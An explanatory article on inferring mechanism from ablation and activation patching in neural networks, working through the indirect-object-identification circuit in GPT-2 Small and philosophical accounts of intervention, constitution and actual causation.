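# Inferring mechanism from ablations and interventions on neural network components

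## What ablation and patching are, and what they are meant to show

Ablation and activation patching are methods for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. In ablation, a researcher disables a part, runs the network as usual and records how the output changes. In patching, the researcher replaces a part's activity with the activity it showed on a different input. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Neuroscientists were using the same logic long before the field existed, inferring what a brain region does from what a patient or an animal can no longer do after damage to that region.

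In the simplest inference from ablation, a researcher removes component C, sees behaviour B fail, and concludes that C does B. A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on separately. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this reasoning to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, who tied causation to the idea that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, say it is natural to expect a network to perform worse without an important component, and that this seems a reasonable definition of importance.

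The conclusion does not follow from the two observations alone, though. It needs at least four more premises.

One premise is that the network has no backup for C. If another component can do the same work, B may survive the removal of C, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that C plays no part in B. If the backup is partial, B weakens a little and C looks minor. This premise matters less for the inference as stated than for the opposite inference, "B survived, so C does not do B". Researchers rely on that opposite inference whenever they rank components by the damage their removal causes and discard the low scorers.

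Removing C must also cause no unrelated damage. Later components take C's output as part of their input, and a value unlike any they received in training can disrupt them in ways that have little to do with B. C may also serve several purposes at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations on that prompt reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that carries any of this information could make the answer wrong, and the wrong answer would look much the same whichever piece was lost.

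The experimenter must also choose a value to replace C's output, because that output is a vector of numbers and has no "off" setting. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes the information C carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the rest of the network treats the input as a different one or as one unlike any it has processed. Only deletion bears on what C contributes, but a drop in performance combines the effects of both.

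The last premise is that the measure must register B and little else. If the researcher scores only whether the model's top answer is right, a component that strongly supports the right answer can seem to do nothing because removing it leaves the top answer unchanged, while one that supports it only slightly can seem decisive because removing it changes the top answer.

### The parts of a transformer

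Almost all the experiments on language models use transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then keeps a running sum of vectors for each token position, called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output to it.

Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: working at one position, a head spreads a fixed budget of weight (its attention) over that position and the earlier ones, and adds to the stream a transformed mixture of what it finds there. MLP blocks (for "multilayer perceptron") are small networks that process each position by itself. One layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve heads and one MLP block, so a stream with value x passes through it in two steps:

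z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x), and then x′ = z + MLP(z).

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to produce logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A further function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Ablation is easy to carry out because the model adds its components' outputs together. A researcher can replace one term of the sum, say h₇(x), with another vector and let the rest of the model run. But every later component then reads the altered sum, so the change affects the output through many routes at once.

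### Ablation, patching and how researchers score them

The number or vector that a component produces on a given input is its activation. Ablation replaces the activation with a value chosen to remove the component's contribution, and four such values are in common use. Zero ablation substitutes zero. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over some dataset. Resample ablation substitutes the activation that the component had on another input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, substitutes the one constant that harms performance least. In symbols, if M(x) is the model's output on input x, and M(x, a) its output when the component's activation is a, the constant is

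a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where L measures how far the altered output lies from the original one and the average runs over the inputs of the task. These choices can lead to quite different estimates of how much a component matters.

Activation patching compares two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version that does not, or that elicits a different answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output, and then runs it on the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its saved clean value. If the clean answer returns, that component carried something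 the answer depends on. This is called denoising. In noising, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks how the output changes. Noising closely resembles resample ablation, except that the researcher has chosen the other input to differ from the clean prompt in a known respect.

Noising and denoising can give different results, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which components P and Q both feed into R. If R needs both of them, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising P alone restores nothing because Q is still corrupted. If R needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising P alone changes nothing because Q is still clean. Their rule of thumb is therefore that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore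 it.

To score the result, most of this work uses the logit difference: the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. The subtraction cancels whatever raises both scores alike. If the choice is between "Mary" and "John", a component that merely makes any name more likely drops out. Researchers often rescale the figure so that experiments are comparable:

(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted),

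where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. A score of 0 means that denoising restored nothing, and a score of 1 that it restored everything.

A component's direct effect is its effect on the output through its own contribution alone, with later components held fixed. Its total effect also includes the effects of any changes it causes in later components. Ablating a component and running the rest of the model as usual measures the total effect. McGrath and colleagues measure the direct effect by converting the component's output directly into logits. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation should also damage whatever depends on the component. In most layers of the 7-billion-parameter model they studied, the total effect was smaller because later layers partly compensated for the ablation.

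### A worked case: "John gave a drink to"

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one small task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification, or IOI, after the grammatical role of the missing name. A three-step procedure solves it: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

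The model does this well, though how well depends on the scoring. Across 100,000 sentences built from fifteen templates, Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The gap probably comes from the measure, since the model can score "Mary" above "John" while scoring some third word above both.

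Wang and colleagues then looked for the model's circuit for the task, meaning a subset of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. They used a technique they called path patching, which replaces one head's activation with its value on another prompt but holds all the other heads at their original values, so that the change can reach the chosen target only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. They looked first for the heads that act directly on the logits, then for the heads that act on those, and so on back towards the input. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

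| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" by way of that copied information, and so also mark the repetition |
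| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", collect the marks and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same with the opposite sign, which lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over some of the copying when the name movers are out of action |

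The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. The table simplifies the circuit. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" members of their groups. Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Wang and colleagues could only guess that the negative name movers let the model hedge against confident mistakes.

To check the circuit, the researchers measured its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Mean-ablating all the other heads reduced the logit difference by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56. The MLP blocks were left on, so the 87% reflects the combined effect of the circuit and these largely unexplained blocks. The circuit also did badly on the researchers' hardest test, a search for sets of heads whose removal from both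 the circuit and the model would make the two behave differently.

GPT-2 Small was already a minor model when Wang and colleagues studied it, and it is tiny compared with the systems in use in 2026. In a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, they found that, unlike in GPT-2 Small, some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the two names. Researchers keep returning to the small model because nobody has analyzed another realistic one in the same detail. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) describe the IOI circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. They attribute this to the slow, largely manual way Wang and colleagues found it, which included knocking out whole groups of heads together.

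### Two ways to corrupt the sentence

Patching on this task needs a corrupted prompt, and two kinds are most common. The swapped-name prompt exchanges the roles of the two people by changing one word, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This is still a valid IOI sentence, and its correct answer is "John". The other kind uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call the collection of such sentences pABC. These sentences are grammatical, but they have no single correct answer because no name occurs twice.

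The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads patching can detect, because patching only reveals components whose activation differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt. The clean prompt and its swapped-name version both contain a repeated name, so a head that only registered "some name occurs twice" would behave the same on both, and patching would miss it. pABC has no repeated name, so patching with it would reveal such a head, along with every head that tracks which names are present. Wang and colleagues chose pABC for their mean ablations for a related reason. An average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, and the ablated heads would have continued to supply it.

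### Necessary, sufficient, contributing, computing

A sentence such as "head 9.9 moves the name" can mean at least four things. The head may be necessary for the behaviour, so that the model no longer prefers "Mary" when the head is removed. It may be sufficient, so that patching its clean activation into a corrupted run restores the preference. It may contribute to the answer on natural inputs, without any intervention on the model. Or it may compute a particular function, in this case copying whichever name it attends to.

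Reports of ablation experiments easily shift from one of these to another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the methods support. In a typical case, a paper reported a patching result as "the" circuit for a behaviour. The count depends on how strictly one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", and they present the work as a pilot study.

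Two heads in GPT-2 Small show how much necessity and sufficiency can differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each of the model's heads in both directions on 1,000 pairs of IOI and pABC prompts. Noising all 144 heads together lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Noising name mover 9.9 alone lowered it by 0.29, and denoising that head raised it by 2.58. Noising induction head 5.5 lowered it by 1.08, and denoising that head raised it by 0.02. Head 5.5 therefore had more than three times the effect of 9.9 under noising, but less than a hundredth of its effect under denoising.

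Both results make sense given what the heads seem to do. The clean activation of 9.9 already contains "Mary", so it helps in any run it is patched into, while in a clean run other heads partly compensate for its loss. Head 5.5 supplies something more like a pointer to the repeated name. The sentence in a pABC run normally contains neither Mary nor John, so restoring the pointer gives the name movers nothing useful to copy. "Necessary" and "sufficient" are matters of degree here, and both depend on the prompt that supplies the other activations.

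Joshi and colleagues define necessity more strictly, as a claim about what the model would have done on one particular prompt, which an average over many prompts cannot establish. This seems less of an obstacle for neural networks than in medicine, since a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the head, although the result will still depend on the replacement value and on how later components respond. Their other warning, which is harder to address, is that showing that a set of heads can produce a behaviour does not show that no other set could, so patching alone cannot establish that those heads are the only mechanism.

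Patching effects may not show what a component contributes on natural inputs, because both kinds of patching put the model into a state it would not otherwise be in. Wang and colleagues identified the backup name movers by their effect in a model whose name movers had already been removed, and that effect is a poor guide to what they do in an intact model. Averages can also mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts exceeded the size of its mean. The natural inputs are also limited to fifteen sentence templates filled with common English first names, which represent little of the ordinary text the model processes.

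The claim that a component computes a particular function is the strongest of the four, and removal alone supports it least. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, the logit difference changed sign, meaning the model now preferred "John". This is almost no evidence that the block performs indirect object identification because, as Zhang and Nanda note, the first MLP block has a large influence on GPT-2's output whatever the task.

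Wang and colleagues had other kinds of evidence for the name movers. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. The researchers also worked out what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Patching can help to establish a function too, if the prompts differ in one property at a time. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one saying which name is repeated and one saying where its first occurrence stands. They built prompts in which each signal was intact or reversed, with a further version in which the name signal was random, and patched the heads' activations from these into ordinary IOI runs. A simple sum fitted the resulting logit differences well:

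logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each term is +1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the name term is 0 when that signal is random. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as the name itself, which no amount of deleting the heads would have revealed. When the authors patched in activations from sentences with a longer opening, so that both occurrences of the name stood further along but equally far apart, the logit difference hardly moved, from 3.56 to 3.57. The position signal therefore seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences. How the heads represent that distance they could not say.

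## What philosophers require of an intervention

To ablate or patch a component is to force a change and see what follows, and not every forced change shows what causes what. One of the most popular accounts of which ones do comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003) he proposed that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while the experimenter holds the other relevant variables fixed. A great deal then depends on what counts as an intervention. Woodward set four conditions, which Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, examine closely. A manipulation I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

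1. I causes X.
2. I overrides X's other causes, so that while I is in force it alone determines X.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

Suppose researchers test whether lower blood pressure prevents strokes by giving patients a drug that lowers it. If doctors prescribe the drug mainly to younger patients, condition 4 fails, because younger people have fewer strokes anyway. Assigning the drug at random solves that problem. If the drug also keeps blood from clotting, condition 3 fails, because the treated patients may have fewer strokes even if lowering blood pressure does nothing to prevent them. Randomisation doesn't solve this problem, since everyone who takes the drug gets both effects. Philosophers call an intervention that fails condition 3 "fat-handed".

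### The conditions applied to a network

Overwriting the output of an attention head meets these conditions better than almost any experiment in medicine, at least if X is "this head's output". The researcher sets the value directly, and it no longer depends on anything the earlier layers computed, which satisfies conditions 1 and 2. Condition 3 holds because a head can affect the logits only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. Condition 4 holds because the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change, so no other cause of the answer differs between the runs.

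Researchers usually want to make claims about content too, for instance that the head supplies the information about the name. X is then the name information, and the same overwrite can be fat-handed with respect to it, because the vector may carry other information. The size of the error is known for the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, which carry separate name and position signals. By the formula Wang and colleagues fitted, reversing both signals lowers the logit difference by 2 × (2.31 + 0.99) = 6.60, while reversing the name signal alone lowers it by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. A researcher who replaced the whole vectors and attributed the result to the name signal would overstate its effect more than threefold.

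Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, think ablation is generally limited because single neurons often encode several properties and networks often spread one property over many neurons. An ablation can therefore delete unrelated content while leaving copies of the target information elsewhere.

Iterative nullspace projection is more selective than ablation. To remove grammatical number, for example, a researcher trains a linear classifier to tell singular from plural using the model's activations. The classifier identifies a direction in activation space, and the researcher deletes the part of each activation that lies along it. The researcher then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats the process until classifiers can no longer detect number. If the model now does worse, it was presumably using grammatical number. The method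 still removes anything else that lies along the deleted directions, and it misses information that a linear classifier cannot detect.

If a later head behaves differently because head 9.9 has lost its output, the ablation still satisfies condition 3, since the change reached the later head through 9.9's output, which is the variable the researcher set. Baumgartner and Gebharter describe a fat-handed intervention as one that influences its effect along two or more causal paths. Taken literally, that definition would cover nearly every ablation in a transformer, because a head's output reaches the logits both directly and through many later components. But Woodward's condition allows any number of paths, provided they all go through X.

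Self-repair, in which later components offset part of the loss, is therefore a separate problem from fat-handedness and needs a different remedy. A researcher can address fat-handedness with a narrower intervention that changes the name signal and leaves the position signal alone. This doesn't prevent self-repair, because later components can compensate for a narrow change as well as for a broad one. The researcher can deal with self-repair by holding the later components fixed and measuring the direct effect, but this doesn't separate two signals that travel in the same vector. Woodward's theory covers effects measured with the later components fixed and effects measured with them free to respond. He calls X a direct cause of Y if intervening on X changes Y when the experimenter fixes every other variable, and a contributing cause if the influence runs through intermediate steps.

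### Code that ablates the wrong thing

All of this assumes that the code overwrites the head it is supposed to overwrite. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that did not. In GPT-2 Small each of the twelve heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into one list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix, the output projection, to get what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream:

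block output = W₁c₁ + W₂c₂ + … + W₁₂c₁₂,

where c₇ stands for the 64 numbers from head 7 and W₇ for the columns of the matrix that act on them. To ablate head 7, the code should set c₇ to zero. The faulty program waited for the finished block output and zeroed 64 of its 768 entries. By that stage every entry is a mixture of contributions from all twelve heads. In Woodward's terms the program fails condition 1, since c₇ keeps its value, and it also tampers with the other eleven heads.

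The mistake is easy to make because the standard software returns the block's output after the mixing. Researchers can easily overlook it, since the model's answers still change. Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model reads four unrelated words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions correlated at r = 0.057, which is practically no relationship, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. Huang did not survey other people's code, so it is unclear how many published results contain the error.

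Huang then used the correct version to test what conclusions a head ablation can support. Huang chose the five heads that mattered most on one set of 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Five heads drawn at random had an average effect of 0.029, and five drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads had an average effect of 0.051. None of the 1,000 draws of each kind reached 0.412.

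So the heads matter for copying, but not necessarily for copying in particular. When Huang zeroed the same five heads on small addition problems, the loss was about 0.27, two-thirds of the loss on copying. The gap between the tasks, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not convincingly so (p = 0.078). In a larger run, with 500 examples of each task, the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, however, the gap was 0.492, and no random set matched it (p = 0.001).

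Addition is a poor comparison task for GPT-2 Small, which got none of the sums right even before ablation. Still, the list of heads gives some reason to suspect general disruption. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and almost everything later in the model depends on them. None is among the four induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified, although continuing a repeated sequence is what induction heads are supposed to do. Huang also used only zero ablation, which can itself disrupt later layers.

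### Intervening on a part and on the whole

"Fat-handed" is also used in a dispute about mechanisms and their parts. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, asked how scientists establish that something is a working part of a mechanism and not just located inside it. His answer, mutual manipulability, requires that the candidate be a part of the whole, that intervening on the part change what the whole does, and that intervening on the whole change what the part does. Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of a mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched because certain cells release potassium and lose pressure. A biologist can run a bottom-up experiment by blocking the potassium channels and checking whether the leaves still fold, or a top-down one by touching the leaves and checking whether the cells release potassium.

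Craver meant "intervening" in Woodward's sense, which created a problem. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, pointed out a conflict among Craver's account, Woodward's theory and the common view that parts and wholes do not cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter developed this objection into a proof. A leaf cannot fold without some change in its parts, so a touch that makes it fold must also change something in its cells. If the folding does not cause what the cells do, the touch must affect the cells by a path that does not go through the folding, which violates condition 3. The same holds for any other cause of the folding, so every intervention on a whole that changes its parts is fat-handed.

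Folding a leaf always changes some of its parts, whereas a chemist might find a drug that lowers blood pressure and does nothing else. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, gives a cruder example of accidental fat-handedness, in which someone stops a moving car by hitting it with a huge hammer and also smashes the windshield. It is accidental because there are other ways to stop a car that leave the windshield intact.

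Woodward later relaxed his third condition to permit paths through the parts on which X depends. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that under the relaxed theory, part and whole count as causes of each other unless a cause must also be able to change before its effect does. Even with that requirement, they say, a few successful manipulations prove little, since a touch that separately affected the folding and the cells would produce the same data. They propose treating the fat-handedness as evidence. If researchers keep finding new ways to make the leaf fold, and each also changes something in a given set of cells, the best explanation is that those cells are part of the mechanism.

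Romero's version, as Krickel reconstructs it, is stricter because it also requires that every intervention on the part change the whole. Krickel objects that parts often fail this test, because a mechanism can work the same way despite some changes in a part. She also objects that Baumgartner and Gebharter's version applies to sets of parts and cannot be used to determine which members belong in the set.

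In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini disputes that there are two paths. He compares the situation to pushing a cart full of groceries, where one push moves both the cart and the groceries. Krickel replied in the comments that the number of paths is not important, because the argument needs only that the intervention changes two variables, neither of which causes the other.

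### Craver's reply

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, concede that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts in Woodward's sense. They deny that scientists ever tried. On their reading a mechanism is a process that leads from an input to an output, and a top-down experiment intervenes on the input. Touching the leaf comes before the potassium release and causes it in the ordinary way. To be part of the mechanism is to lie causally between the input and the output, and three experiments together can establish this. Their example is a worm that backs away when something taps its head. The same experiments are familiar from work on language models:

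| Experiment | In the worm | In GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part | Tap the head with a neuron disabled, and see whether the worm still backs away | Run "John gave a drink to" with head 9.9 ablated or noised, and read the logits |
| Stimulate the part | Activate the neuron without a tap, and see whether the worm backs away | Patch 9.9's clean activation into a corrupted run, and see whether "Mary" gains |
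| Supply the input | Tap the head, and record the neuron as the worm backs away | Run the clean prompt, and record what 9.9 attends to as the model answers |

Some philosophers also require the activity that the experimenter produces to be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity that occurs naturally. Brushing a worm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but this does not mean that brushing leads to cell death through the neuron's firing. Patching meets the requirement more easily than zero ablation does, because it inserts an activation that the attention head produces on some prompt.

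Head 9.9 passes all three tests, judging by the results of Wang and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Induction head 5.5 fails the second, at least when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, because denoising the head restored almost nothing. Head 5.5 may still be part of the mechanism, since Craver and colleagues offer their tests as sufficient but not necessary. They name two kinds of parts that the tests miss. A person can lose one of two kidneys without any change in the concentration of the blood, because the other takes over. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the pedal axle turns, is indispensable to pedalling, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating it.

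### The objection of Baumgartner and Casini

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think the reply gives up what made the original account valuable. Craver wanted a relation between part and whole that was different from causation, but the reply leaves only a search for the causal steps between an input and an output. He also wanted to tell parts from non-parts. Tests that are only sufficient cannot do this, because a candidate that fails them may still be a part.

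They also complain that "causally between" has no clear meaning. If it means only that some causal path runs from the input through the part to the output, two of the three experiments would be enough and the matching requirement would be redundant. If it is supposed to cover the bicycle's bracket, then the part need not respond to the input at all, and gravity might count as a part of every bicycle ride. If it means that influence flows from the input through the part to the output, they have a counterexample. In one background condition, the part responds to the input but has no effect on the output. In two others, the part affects the output but doesn't respond to the input. A scientist who happens to run each experiment under a favourable condition will see all of them succeed, although influence never passes from the input through the part to the output.

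For language models this is a practical worry, because every prompt is a background condition. A researcher might record a head's attention on one set of sentences, ablate the head on another, and combine two findings that never hold for the same prompt. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test in which the experimenter changes the input while holding the alternative routes at their earlier values. Noising a single head comes very close to this, because the heads that do not depend on it keep their clean values. The answer can change only if, in the same setting, the head responds to the difference between the prompts and the output responds to the head. Zero or mean ablation tests only whether the output responds to the head.

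Baumgartner and Casini favour an alternative that develops the earlier idea of unavoidable fat-handedness. On this view, a mechanism's parts belong to a smallest set such that every cause of the whole's behaviour also changes at least one member, and this must remain true however many further causes researchers discover. Both kidneys qualify, but the bracket does not. Because the condition covers causes not yet discovered, no finite number of experiments can establish that it holds.

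### What the dispute means for ablation

Most of this argument concerns top-down experiments, whereas ablation is bottom-up. Interventions on a whole are fat-handed because the whole cannot change without its parts changing. A part can change without changing the whole, so Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that surgical interventions on parts can exist. But if changing a part also changes the whole, they count the intervention as a common cause of both, which makes it fat-handed too.

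Whether that applies to an ablated head depends on what the researcher treats as the outcome. The logits are computed after the head and do not contain it, so "this head's output affects the logits" is an ordinary causal claim and is not in dispute. But "this head is part of the mechanism for indirect object identification" is a claim about a whole that includes the head, and ablation alone does not show whether it is true.

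An ablation can break a behaviour by removing something that merely supports it. In Craver's original example, people cannot complete words in a memory test if their heart stops, but setting them the test does not change their heartbeat in the relevant way, so he classed the heartbeat as a background condition. He included the top-down half of his account to exclude such conditions. It is similarly unclear whether the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small is a component or a background condition, since removing it ruins the model's performance on this task and on many others. Philosophers disagree even about simple machines. Craver and colleagues now count a bicycle's bracket as a component, but Baumgartner and Casini do not.

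An ablation with no effect is harder still to interpret. Craver's 2007 account allowed scientists to declare a part irrelevant if changing the part did not change the behavior of the whole, and changing the behavior of the whole did not change the part, but only on the assumption that nothing was compensating for the loss. Baumgartner and Gebharter state the same assumption explicitly and suppose that further interventions cancel any compensating response. A researcher who removes one attention head and lets the rest of the model run has not made those further interventions, so other components may be compensating for the missing head.

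## Overdetermined and preempted causes among network components

The backups that complicate ablation are also counterexamples to the simplest form of the theory behind it, the counterfactual theory of causation. David Lewis gave that theory its modern form in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), his test is that if two events c and e both happened, e causally depends on c when e would not have happened without c.

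Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so the simplest counterfactual analysis implies that neither throw caused it to shatter. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, conceded that this analysis fails when causes are redundant.

### Three small networks

In symmetric overdetermination, two causes are active at once, and each would be enough to produce the effect alone. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and keeps a backup cause from doing so. Joint causes are each necessary, so neither produces the effect alone.

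Each of the three networks has two components, A₁ and A₂, and an output B. The input x is 1 on a prompt that calls for the behaviour and 0 on one that doesn't. Both components copy x, except that in the preemption network A₂ also takes A₁ as an input. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

- Overdetermination: B = 1 − ReLU(1 − A₁ − A₂)
- Preemption: A₂ = ReLU(x − A₁), and B = A₁ + A₂
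- Joint causes: B = ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 1)

The formulas for overdetermination and joint causes come from a toy transformer in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The activations below are for x = 1 with zero ablation, written as A₁, A₂ → B.

| Run | Overdetermination | Preemption | Joint causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
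| A₁ ablated | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| A₂ ablated | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| Both ablated | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The outputs for overdetermination and preemption are identical in every row, so ablations scored by the output alone cannot distinguish the two, even if every combination is tested. The activation of A₂ in the intact run does distinguish them, since it is 1 under overdetermination and 0 under preemption.

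Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, reach the same conclusion from a version of the story in which both children throw rocks at the bottle and Suzy's arrives first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from the other child's. Identifying Suzy's throw as the cause requires another variable for whose rock hit the bottle. A researcher with access to a network can read the value of such a variable directly, whereas a court may have to infer it from evidence such as the angle of a bullet wound.

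### Halpern and Pearl's repair

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea that effects depend on their causes, but let the experimenter test for dependence under altered circumstances. Their definition applies to a set of equations like those above and to one particular input. Roughly, the fact that X has its actual value is a cause of an outcome if:

1. X does have that value, and the outcome does occur.
2. There are other variables W, and values for them, such that (a) with W at those values, changing X would remove the outcome, and (b) with X at its actual value, the outcome survives when the experimenter sets any or all of W to those values, even after restoring any of the remaining variables to what they actually were.
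3. X includes nothing superfluous.

In the overdetermination network, let the outcome be "B is at least 1" and let W be A₂, held at 0. Changing A₁ from 1 to 0 now changes B from 1 to 0, which satisfies (a). If A₁ stays at 1, B stays at 1 even though A₂ is 0, which satisfies (b). So A₁ is a cause, and by symmetry so is A₂. The equivalent experiment is to ablate A₂ first and then test whether A₁ affects B.

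The test gives the commonsense answer for the preemption network. With A₂ held at its actual value of 0, ablating A₁ removes the outcome, so A₁ counts as a cause. The silent backup, A₂, fails the test. While A₁ is 1, no possible activation of A₂ brings B below 1. If the experimenter sets A₁ to 0 to expose the backup, the outcome does not occur with A₂ at its actual value of 0, so condition (b) fails.

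This repair requires someone to choose W and its values, and a permissive choice can make almost anything count as a cause. In a standard counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival because it lets us suppose that the coffee was poisoned. The same problem arises in a network with an interfering component I, a suppressor S, and B = 1 − ReLU(I − S). On a prompt where S is 1 and I is 0, changing S to 0 leaves B unchanged. But if I is set to 1, B depends on S. A researcher free to set I this way could credit S with a right answer that it did nothing to produce.

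Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a counterintuitive example in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The two losing voters are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if a third candidate who receives no votes is added, because one can then imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to that candidate.

There are two main ways to limit the experimenter's freedom to set other variables. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added a theory of normality to rule out far-fetched circumstances. For a network, the counterpart would be to allow only combinations of activations that natural prompts produce. The 2015 modification uses a simpler rule, under which the experimenter may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. This also makes the problem easier to compute,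 though deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is still NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Researchers also isolate a direct effect by holding later components at their actual values while ablating an earlier one. In the preemption network, the direct effect of A₁ is therefore 1, the whole output, however good the backup is. In the overdetermination network it is 0, because A₂ stays at 1. Accordingly, under Halpern's modified definition, the preempting component is a cause, but each overdetermining component is only part of a cause, which is the pair. The idle suppressor is also only part of a cause, because S being 1 and I being 0 form a cause together. The stricter rule therefore can't exclude the bodyguard as a full cause without also excluding Suzy and Billy.

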